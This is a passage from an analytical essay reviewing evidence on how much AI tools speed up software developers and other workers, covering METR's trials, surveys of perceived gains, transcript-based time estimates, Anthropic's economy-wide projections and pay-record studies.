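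In February 2026 METR called the data from its newer trial an unreliable signal of AI's effect on developers. It thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it based this on conversations with participants and treated the measurements as very weak evidence about the size of the increase. METR also did not report an average belief alongside the new estimates, so there is no updated figure for the perception gap.

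### Which way the faults push the estimates

The most serious fault was that the developers who expect most from AI refused to work without it and so did not take part, which probably makes the measured gain too small. Developers in the earlier trial expected savings and were slowed down instead, but the slowdown was smaller where they expected larger savings. Those who refuse therefore probably gain more than those who join, even if they exaggerate how much.

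Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed reported withholding tasks, which biases the result in the same direction. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a multiplier of 1.9x. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial will show no gain.

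METR thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected. The affected tasks are a minority by number, but the bias depends on how many hours they would take without AI. The new developers' measured saving was 4%. Even if AI could do all their withheld work instantly, that work would have to make up about 48% of their total hours without AI for their true multiplier to be 2x. In the example, a single task out of ten makes up 53% of those hours. So the trial can't rule out a multiplier of 2x, though reaching it would take a lot of withheld work.

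The pay cut probably made both problems worse. Someone who would do tedious coding by hand for $150 an hour may refuse to do it for $50. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, and that lower pay contributed. If METR had kept the old rate, the rise in refusals would have been clearer evidence that developers had come to value AI more.

Developers also failed to finish some of the tasks they had submitted, particularly when they couldn't use AI. If they gave up on the slow ones, the finished tasks in the group without AI would be the easier ones, and AI would look less useful than it was. This was a small problem in the earlier trial, where developers left seven tasks unfinished in the group without AI and six in the group with it. Those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI.

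Timing the work was a new difficulty, and it could bias the results in either direction. A developer might need an hour to do a task by hand. With an agent, the same developer might spend ten minutes on instructions, work on something else for an hour while the agent runs, and then check the result for 20 minutes. The multiplier is 2x if only the 30 minutes of attention are counted and 0.67x if all 90 minutes are, although the developer also got an hour of other work done. METR does not know which of these times its participants reported, and some told it that they found the question hard. The screen recordings that confirmed the reported times in the earlier trial would not solve this, because a recording of someone doing two things at once doesn't show how to divide the time between them.

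Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. The comparison of times understates AI's benefit if they wrote more tests with it, and overstates the benefit if their code was worse.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. The two largest faults would indeed make the estimates too low. But because the lower bound is close to zero, it rules out almost none of the multipliers people report.

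### Earlier and later trials

Most of the well-known trials before METR's found gains. In 2022, Peng and colleagues had 95 developers write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code, needed about 56% less time, a multiplier of 2.3x. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, notes that GitHub's own researchers produced this figure and that it became the most repeated productivity number in the literature reviewed. Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled a lot of the code that language models are trained on.

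Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks and found that ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and improved the quality. Google had 96 of its developers do a set task in 2024, and those with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the rest.

Cui and colleagues followed 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, some of whom were randomly given Copilot. Developers with Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week. In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a German team lead's review of the evidence, Thomas (2026) calculates that the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Thomas adds that the effect was clearly larger than its margin of error only at Microsoft.

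These results conflict with METR's less than they appear to. A short exercise with clear instructions gives AI an advantage that it lacks in a million lines of someone else's code. A count of pull requests can also rise when people split their work into smaller pieces. But results about time or output can't show whether people judged their own gain correctly unless the trial also records what they believed it was.

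Thomas describes an experiment that came close to this comparison. Over three weeks, a large software company compared 106 developers, some new to Copilot, some without access and some who had used it for longer. The number of code changes, the number of pull requests and the time spent did not change measurably, yet 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. This resembles the gap METR found, but it is weaker evidence that the developers were mistaken. A positive change could mean less tedium rather than more speed, and a trial this short and small could easily miss a real gain.

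*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) recorded both times and opinions. Participants made a standard series of edits to the design of a social media app, and those who finished took 20% less time with AI. They also rated the tasks as 16% easier, but a rating of ease is not an estimate of minutes saved, so the two figures can't be subtracted as they can in METR's trial. The time figure also excludes everyone who didn't finish. If AI helped slower people finish, their times would count only in the group with AI and make the saving look too small.

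*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a November systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. This fits METR's finding, but much of the difference could come from comparing separate studies with different people and tools. The review counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used five of them. METR's early-2025 trial is more direct evidence because it compared the same developers' beliefs and measured times on the same tasks.

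### What a trial can't measure

METR's fixed task lists make the times comparable, but they exclude much of what people now do with AI, because nobody lists a task that they would never consider doing by hand. If someone did list such a task and it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, they would probably abandon it. Counting output, as Cui and colleagues did, includes new kinds of work, but it gives a pull request that nobody needed the same weight as one that fixed a serious fault. Both designs therefore leave out part of the value multiplier.

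Effort matters to the person working, as well as time. After METR's early-2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI had felt like less effort. If that lets them work for longer, their daily output could rise even though each task takes more time. METR timed separate tasks, so it would not have measured this.

The baseline is changing as well. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who use AI a lot may get worse at working without it. Suppose a task took someone 60 minutes by hand in 2021, and now takes 40 minutes with AI, or 80 by hand because they are out of practice. A trial today would measure a multiplier of 2x, although the person is only 1.5 times as fast as in 2021. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. An employer deciding whether to take AI away needs the 2x figure, and someone asking how much faster software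 development has become since 2021 needs the 1.5x figure.

Paying more might persuade some people to work without AI again. METR has considered running shorter, more intensive experiments for higher pay, and assigning tasks so that participants can't choose or withhold them. Its November pilot used an assigned task and measured hours of active human work, excluding time an agent ran by itself. But everyone in the pilot had AI, so it could not test people's beliefs about working without it.

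## Why people misjudge their own gain

The developers in METR's 2025 trial estimated their gain as a single factor, so their answers don't show whether they misjudged their time with AI or the time they would have taken without it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked about the two separately, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and summarizing an article. One group of 600 American adults predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with help, either from AI or from another person. A second group of 1,001 did the tasks, each randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

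| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Multiplier | 2.3x | 1.1x |

People estimated roughly how long tasks would take them unaided, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they had expected. The measured saving from AI was 7.5 seconds, small enough to be due to chance. Participants expected a highly intelligent human helper to save much less time than AI, cutting the time only from 94 to 83 seconds, but nobody tested that estimate.

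These were predictions rather than memories, and they came mostly from people who did not do the tasks. Each task takes under five minutes, and GPT-4o is far weaker than the agents people use now. Someone looking back on a month of work with agents may also make other mistakes.

### Judging time by effort

An hour spent watching an agent work is less tiring than an hour of writing code, so it may seem shorter. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion study of 1,237 people by the same researchers, found that AI reduced effort without reducing the average time. Reported effort fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. People found 15 of the 24 tasks significantly less effortful with AI, but finished only three of them significantly faster. People who pasted the instructions into the chatbot instead of writing their own prompt saved some effort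 but no significant amount of time.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saved effort with saved time, but they did not test this directly. The people who predicted the times had not recently done the tasks, so the ease of those tasks can't have misled them, although they may have remembered earlier, easy sessions with AI. A better test would ask the same people to estimate their time and effort after each task. If the explanation is right, people should underestimate their time most on the tasks where AI saved the most effort.

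METR's trial gives only anecdotes about effort. Some developers found work easier with AI, but Becker and colleagues quote one who noticed no difference.

Research on time perception partly supports the idea. According to *Brain Signatures of Time Perception in Virtual Reality* (2025), earlier studies commonly found that a higher mental load makes people overestimate a duration when they judge it afterwards. If so, easier work should seem shorter when a survey asks people about last month. But the same studies found the opposite when people knew in advance that they would have to judge the time, and in the virtual reality experiment itself, an extra mental task made intervals seem longer. Findings about short intervals in a laboratory also may not apply to a month of work, which people probably estimate by reasoning rather than by how long it felt.

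People can at least distinguish between liking a tool and saving time with it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers and found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they saved only 30 minutes, and over 100 saved more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

### Remembering the successes

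People can't recall a whole month of work when they answer a survey question, so they probably think of examples, and a task that shrank from a day to an hour is easier to remember than a meeting that took as long as ever. Suppose someone used to spend ten hours of a 40-hour week on code, and AI makes that part five times as fast. The same week's work now takes 32 hours, so the multiplier is 1.25x. If they remember the code but forget 20 of the other 30 hours, they will compare 20 hours with 12 and answer 1.67x.

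This error is likely to be largest just after a new model comes out. People will notice which tasks have become fast, but may need some weeks to find out which remaining tasks now hold them up.

The evidence for this cause is thin. No study described here has checked whether people who use AI forget failures faster than successes, so the explanation rests on general ideas about memory. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, notes that in earlier surveys, developers who accepted more AI suggestions generally felt more productive. They might remember each accepted suggestion as a small success, but accepting more suggestions may also make them more productive. Developers remember some failures too. One participant in METR's trial recalled wasting at least an hour on an attempt with AI before undoing all the changes and writing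 the code by hand.

### Prompting, waiting and repair

There is better evidence that people overlook the work of using AI. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing their prompts and 37.6 seconds dealing with the replies. Writing the prompts alone took longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task. On the easier tasks, participants with AI took 70 seconds and those without it took 60, even though 41% of all prompts were pasted from the instructions.

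Reading AI's answers can also take longer than people expect. One task in the companion study was to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example. People predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow. One participant told GPT-4o that this was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms.

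On longer work, overlooked time seems to explain only part of the error. Screen recordings from METR's trial show that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. That is about 15 minutes for work that took 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it. A developer who forgot all 15 would still remember 104 minutes, yet the developers believed they had needed 80. To make up the other 24 minutes, they would have had to overlook more time, such as time spent writing prompts or being idle, which was somewhat more common with AI, or else overestimate how long the work would have taken by hand.

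People probably also notice when they are waiting. *Counting the Wait* (2026), a study of delays imposed by a computer system, found that people reliably judged longer waits as longer, and that waits felt longer without a display of the remaining time. But those participants had to sit through the delay, while someone waiting for an agent can do something else. One developer in METR's trial spent the time on Twitter and might not have counted it as part of the task.

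It is easy to leave repairs out of an estimate of the time AI saves, because they come later. After a colleague reviewed their code, METR's developers spent an average of 15 further minutes on it if they had been allowed to use AI, and nine if they had not. The difference could be due to chance, but an early estimate will miss this work either way, as with the tutorial that Mythos Preview wrote.

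### Forgetting how long work took by hand

Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiments predicted their unaided time well, but on tasks that almost everybody still does without AI. Even on such tasks, the companion study found that people overestimated their unaided time by about 24 seconds for writing and underestimated it by 29 seconds for tasks such as summarizing. The first error would make AI look more useful than it is, and the second less useful.

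The time a professional task will take is harder to predict. One developer in METR's trial expected to need an hour to fix the "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" error but fixed it without AI in 24 minutes. If the task had been randomly assigned to be done with AI and had also taken 24 minutes, the developer could have credited AI with a 2.5x speed-up that did not exist.

Such errors should grow as people stop working without AI, because they are no longer reminded how long tasks take without it. METR (2026) has documented how unwilling developers have become to work without AI. This shows that they are losing the basis for comparison, but not whether they misremember how long tasks used to take, or in which direction. Researchers could find out by asking developers how long certain old tasks took and checking the answers against records from before they used agents.

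### Expectation and self-interest

After the trial, METR's developers gave estimates close to their forecasts, even though they had used the tools for many hours in between. They may have largely repeated what they had expected. Economists and machine learning experts who did not take part predicted even larger time savings, so people can be too optimistic about AI without misremembering the work.

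Experiments with fake AI can isolate the effect of expectation, because the AI provides no real help. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told participants that an AI system was watching them by webcam and choosing word puzzles of suitable difficulty. In the second of two experiments, participants rated their performance higher with the supposed system, although their error rate did not change significantly.

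Later studies differ on whether believing that AI is helping makes people faster. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse and were sometimes told that AI was improving its movements. They expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but afterwards they didn't rate it as easier to use, and they were no faster or more accurate. An experiment this small could miss a modest effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants responded faster with a fake AI even after the researchers had told them to expect poor performance from it. If belief in AI makes people work faster, someone who reports having been faster is right about the gain, but it came from the belief rather than from the AI's help.

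Using AI does not necessarily correct people's expectations about how much time it saves. In a third experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do their first two tasks with AI or alone. Those who had used AI were then less likely to agree that the easy tasks that followed were faster to do alone, and they used AI for 44.5% of them, compared with 27.7% in the other group. AI did not save time on these tasks. The experiment covered only one session, so months of use might have a different effect.

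Studies of test scores give mixed results on whether people overrate themselves when using AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores on a reasoning test by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four. In contrast, the 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) underestimated their scores on a six-question test, by an average of 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences between that study's groups could be due to chance. Both results are about scores rather than time, so they are only indirect evidence about productivity estimates.

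Self-interest can lead an AI company's staff, or managers who approved a large AI budget, to give higher estimates, but it could also lead people to give lower ones. An engineer who reports a 3x gain may expect more work or worry that the company will need fewer engineers. To measure these effects, a company could make the survey anonymous for a random half of its staff and compare the two halves' answers.

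People can make large errors even without self-interest. The outside experts had no need to justify their own use of the tools, and Becker and colleagues offered them up to $50, and in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction, but their predictions were still far off. The payment may have been too small to make them think hard, but their error suggests that a modest reward for accuracy would not make survey answers reliable.

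### Who answers, and what the question lets them say

Surveys and trials can disagree even if everyone judges their own gain correctly, because people with large gains may be more likely to answer a survey and less willing to join a trial. METR's survey and its newer trial may have differed in this way. Even in the first trial, one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another because they did not want to do half their work without AI. But differences in who takes part cannot explain why the 16 developers in that trial misjudged their own gains. When METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had collected both beliefs and field measurements of the same quantity from the same people.

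The wording of questions can also hide losses. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* points out that someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that AI made no difference or that it slowed them down. This may partly explain why, among the results the paper reviewed, 71% of those based on perceptions were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures. The paper treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because some of the studies it reviewed contributed several results. The copies question lets people report a loss, because it allows answers below 1.

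### Reasons the answers might be too low

Asking people how much faster they work can leave out valuable work that AI made possible, as with the biologist who could not program. Suppose AI saves a researcher 20% of the time on their usual tasks, and they use that time for a study in a field where they have no training. If asked how much faster they do their usual tasks, they would correctly answer 1.25x. But if the study is worth as much as everything else they did that month, the value of their work has doubled.

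People may also underestimate how often they use AI. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group given the choice used it for 47%. On five of the tasks, only about 2% expected to use it, but 21% to 54% of the other group did. AI saved no time in this experiment, so people had no savings to miss. At work, someone who doesn't notice dozens of small uses could fail to count the time they save.

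In some settings, people's reports agree with records, at least about whether AI helps. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, doctors used a tool that drafts notes from their conversations with patients. They reported spending less time on notes, and the records system logged less time too. Their estimates were modest, such as 15 minutes a day or two hours a week, and one doctor had saved far less time than expected. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of respondents said AI coding tools had increased their productivity, and computer logs showed that AI users' typing grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for other developers. Typing is a poor measure of productivity, so this is weaker evidence than the doctors' records.

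Surveys may also give higher figures than trials because they are more recent. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the relevant surveys in 2025 or later, when AI could do much more by itself. A trial of a tool that suggested the next line of code does not contradict people who report 2x with an agent.

### Why the 2025 trial gives no standard discount

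It is tempting to correct survey answers by the error in METR's 2025 trial. The developers believed that AI had reduced their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, when it had increased it to 1.19. There are at least three ways to apply this to someone who claims a 4x gain:

- **As a ratio of times.** The true time was 1.19 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.49 times the believed time, so the corrected multiplier is 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7x.
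- **As an addition to the fraction of time needed.** A 4x gain means needing 0.25 of the original time. Adding the error of 0.39 gives 0.64, and 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.6x.
- **As a subtraction from the multiplier.** The developers believed in 1.25x and the measured figure was 0.84x, a difference of about 0.4. The corrected multiplier is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6x.

| Claimed gain | Ratio of times | Added to fraction of time | Subtracted from multiplier |
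|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x | 0.85x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x | 3.6x |
| 10x | 6.7x | 2.0x | 9.6x |

All three rules reproduce the trial's result in the first row, but they diverge as the claims get larger. The trial cannot show which rule is right because it provides only one average belief and one average effect.

Which correction is right depends on why people are wrong. If they forget a constant share of the time they spend with AI, or exaggerate their unaided time by a constant factor, the ratio is correct. If they overlook prompting and checking that take a fixed share of their unaided time, the addition is correct. But the addition assumes that the true multiplier can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.6x, even for someone who believes AI does their work instantly. The subtraction has no obvious justification, and it leaves the largest claims almost unchanged.

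The size of the error is uncertain too. Across the trial's confidence interval, the ratio rule reduces 4x to between 2.3x and 3.1x, and the addition reduces it to between 1.2x and 2.1x. Both ranges assume that the developers' average belief is exact and that the error is the same for other people and newer tools.

A correction taken from one setting can fail badly in another. On the short tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiment, people predicted a gain of 2.3x. The three rules would correct this to 1.5x, 1.2x and 1.9x, but the measured gain was 1.1x. The same corrections could be too large for people who have already lowered their answers because they know about METR's trial, as METR's own staff may have done.

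## Session transcripts and counts of output

Records of AI sessions avoid some of these errors, because they show what a person did and when, without relying on memory. They do not show how long the same work would have taken by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to estimate that. The result is a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

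If the model estimates that a bug fix would have taken an engineer three hours without AI, and the engineer spent 30 minutes on it with AI, the factor is 6x. This is a kind of new-task multiplier, but it covers only the tasks people used AI for.

### Seven people and 5,305 transcripts

In February 2026, METR researcher Amy Deng tried the method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. GPT-4o first shortened the long transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions, but kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then identified the successful requests and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. Deng told GPT-5 to count failed and abandoned work as zero and to ignore work that exists only because of AI, such as setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs the agents had introduced.

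To measure the time people spent, Deng counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many sessions the person was using. For example, if an engineer starts two agents shortly after 9:00, does something else while they run, and answers both at 9:45, that counts as two windows, or 20 minutes. If each task would have taken two hours by hand, the factor is 240 ÷ 20 = 12x. Counting each session's windows separately would give 40 minutes and a factor of 6.

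This rule excludes the time an agent runs by itself, which had confused participants in METR's newer trial. But it can overcount or undercount a person's time. A message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing doesn't count at all.

The best estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x, or from about 1.5x to 13x after allowing for variation between days. The last column of the table converts each factor into a multiplier for an eight-hour day, assuming that AI saves no time outside Claude Code.

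| Staff member | Average number of main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor | Multiplier for an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 11.3 | 11.6x | Not applicable |
| B | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

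The median factor is 3.9x, but the median multiplier for the day is about 1.9x. The multiplier for the whole month would be even lower for people like D and G, who used Claude Code on just 11 days.

Person A worked with AI agents on 26 days, for more than 11 hours a day. At a factor of 11.6x, each day would equal about 130 hours of unaided work, or more than three ordinary working weeks. Person A often had ten or more terminal sessions open, and wrote detailed plans so that agents could sometimes work alone for one to three hours. Across the group, days with more agents running at once tended to have higher factors. In METR's 2025 trial, developers worked on one task at a time, so Deng thinks such trials may miss part of the productivity gain.

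But extra tasks done in parallel may also be worth less. In A's most extreme session, with a factor of 196x, an agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification after just two messages. GPT-5 estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand. Someone working by hand might have ruled out most of the tools after a quick look.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Deng believes the true productivity multipliers were substantially lower than these factors, partly because AI leads people to take on less valuable work. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time the eight would have taken unaided. If they were worth nothing, a factor of 4x on that person's assisted work would fall to about 2.1x.

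GPT-5 also seems to have overestimated the unaided time. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It assessed each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone gave up and started again in a new session. METR's staff also mostly do work they specialize in, which they would finish faster than the general "experienced software engineer" whose time GPT-5 had to estimate.

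The bound is soft because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI. If someone saved even more time with a chatbot on non-coding work, their overall multiplier could exceed the factor. Deng considers this unlikely for these seven people.

Deng also asked several of them, at the end of a day or the start of the next, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was below the best estimate from that person's transcripts, and most were below the estimate's 90% confidence interval. So a transcript estimate can be higher than a person's own estimate, which the 2025 trial suggests may already be too high.

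### One hundred thousand conversations

Anthropic applied a similar method to 100,000 conversations with its Claude chatbot in 2025. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduced the time by 80%, a 5x speedup.

The savings varied greatly between kinds of work. Checking diagnostic images took only 20% less time, perhaps because experts already do it quickly. At the other extreme, people took 11 minutes to finish curriculum work that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, making them about 25 times as fast.

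Claude could not see what people did after the conversation. If a teacher spent another hour correcting the curriculum and adapting it to a class, the total time would be 71 minutes and the factor would be 3.8x. Anthropic acknowledges that this missing time could make its estimates too high, and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller time savings.

### How well do models estimate time?

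METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by its staff, mostly about their own sessions. The model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the staff's on average, with some larger misses. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which measures agreement about ratios rather than minutes. Estimates this accurate can distinguish 10x from 100x, but not 2x from 4x.

Deng notes that 0.83 is higher than the correlations in Anthropic's own test, but Anthropic compared estimates with recorded working times, whereas METR compared GPT-5's estimates with people's estimates. GPT-5 could agree closely with METR's staff and still share their mistakes about how long work takes by hand.

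Anthropic used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had estimated the time in advance and then logged the actual time.

| Estimate | Correlation with actual time (logarithmic) | Correlation of rank order |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers at estimating how long tasks would take. That is fair for ranking the tasks by length, but by the squared logarithmic correlations, the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for about 21%. Claude had a harder job, because it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high more often than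 too low.

In another check, Anthropic reworded its instructions and compared the answers across 1,800 conversations. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93, which shows that Claude's answers are consistent but not that they are accurate. A high correlation also can't rule out a constant error, since doubling every estimate would double every time savings factor without changing the correlation.

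Such differences in scale do occur. Epoch AI had three models from different companies estimate how long 7,524 pull requests in Codex's public code would have taken without AI. The models' estimates agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the choice of model could change the estimated gain from 2x to 5x.

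Epoch AI used the middle estimate to study 41 of the project's core contributors. In the second quarter of 2025, on 2% of the days they contributed code, their work would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. A year later, the share was 8%. The early figure covers only 101 days, but the share was about 1% in each of the next two quarters, so the increase in 2026 looks real. The size of the increase depends heavily on the scale of the estimates. In the latest quarter, 25% of days represented at least 12 hours of unaided work, so if the true times were twice as long, those days would each represent at least 24 hours.

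Epoch AI's data also can't provide a time savings factor, because they don't show how long anyone worked. A contributor who designs a change for three days and then commits all the code on the fourth appears to have done everything in one day.

### From 80% less time to 1.8% a year

Anthropic used its 5x speed-up to estimate Claude's potential effect on the whole US economy. For each occupation, Claude estimated how people divide their time between tasks. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic took the logarithm of the speed-up on each task, assumed no gain on tasks missing from its sample, and weighted the results by time and wages.

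The result is the gain of around 17% described earlier, or 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177. Because 0.177 is a logarithm, the exact multiplier is e^0.177 ≈ 1.19x. If the economy takes ten years to adopt Claude fully, this adds about 1.8% to productivity each year, which would double the US growth rate since 2019. Anthropic does not offer this as a forecast, because the estimate assumes that everyone adopts AI and that the models never improve.

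The logarithm assumes that people keep spending 11% of their time on these tasks. If they did the same work as before, that work would take 0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5 = 0.912 of the time, a multiplier of 1.10x. If Anthropic had asked how long people's new mix of work would take without AI, the answer would have been 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44 times as long. So the same two figures can give a gain of 10%, 19% or 44%.

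Anthropic's estimate would also be too high if, as METR argues, people shift towards the tasks in each category where Claude saves the most time. If Claude can speed up only half of the old work in each category, the gain is 0.055 × ln 5 ≈ 0.09, or about 0.9% a year.

Anthropic has since lowered its estimate for a different reason. Anthropic (2026) used new data from November 2025 on how people used Claude and how often it succeeded. According to the news site The Decoder, adjusting for failures reduced the estimate from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year, and allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it further.

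### Eight times as much code

Counting finished work avoids having to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. For example, Anthropic's merged code per engineer has increased eightfold since 2024, though the company says this figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. If the share was exactly 80%, the other 20% would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that people write more by hand than before. Anthropic explains that it can't identify all of Claude's code, and that other automatic tools produce some of the rest, so the count includes code that nobody typed.

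In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies about the value of researchers' work. If they spent half their time on code before AI, still do, and get no help with anything else, the formula for σ = 1 gives a multiplier of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x. Other values of σ, which measures how well code can replace other work, give almost the same result:

| σ | Speed-up on code needed for 8x output | Share of time on code with AI | Value multiplier |
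|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could explain eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up could explain the increase. These differences almost cancel out when output has grown about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to eightfold.

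The result is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers used to spend on code. At σ = 1, a 30% share would give 1.9x and a 70% share would give 4.3x. Kwa asked people what share seemed reasonable, chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer, and calls the figure substantially uncertain.

The calculation also treats every line as equally useful. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same amount, the real increase is 8 ÷ 1.83 ≈ 4.4-fold, and the value multiplier is about 2.1x. AI probably also speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for this too reduces the multiplier to 1.8x to 2.1x.

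Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter, but the newer models did not seem to write much more verbose code. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, below the 4x in the staff poll. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, which depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly.

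Two ways of counting the same people's output can also give different multipliers. *Vibe Coding* cites September 2025 records of about 10,000 developers, in which AI use was associated with 21% more finished tasks but 98% more pull requests. Pull requests per task therefore rose by about 64%, so either people split their work into smaller pieces or each task needed more changes. Review time also rose by 91%. Counting pull requests would give a multiplier of almost 2x, while counting tasks would give 1.2x.

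### Four years of fixes

The case of Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic combines a count of output with an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The engineer estimated four years, which is ten hours per fix at 2,000 working hours a year. That is believable for a single bug in unfamiliar code, but someone fixing hundreds of similar bugs would probably get faster or write a script for the common ones.

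Even if four years is right, it is a new-task estimate, because the fixes would not have happened without Claude. Suppose a department of 100 engineers does its usual work in April, AI doesn't speed up any of it, and Claude also makes the 800 fixes with almost no supervision. Without AI, the usual work and the fixes would have taken 100 + 48 = 148 engineer-months. The department spent about 100, so the new-task multiplier is 1.48x. The old-task multiplier is 1x, because AI didn't speed up the usual work.

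The gain in value depends on what the fixes were worth. If they were worth five months of an engineer's ordinary work, the value multiplier is 1.05x. They were probably worth less than 48 months of such work, since Anthropic had not assigned people to them. They could have been worth more if the errors had only recently become serious, for example because they affected many more customers.

### Stated gains and pay records

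Pay and staffing records don't depend on workers' beliefs or a model's estimates. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to monthly government records of their pay and hours. The late-2024 survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software development, marketing and teaching. About 22% of the people invited responded, compared with 2% of those METR emailed for its survey.

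Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained people to use them, 19% of users said they saved more than an hour per day of use. In an eight-hour day, that is a multiplier of at least 1.14x. Chatbot users also earned 4% to 9% more than similar colleagues, but they had already done so before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much users' and non-users' pay and hours had changed since then. They found no difference, and could rule out an average effect above 2%. They also found no effect on the pay of people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour.

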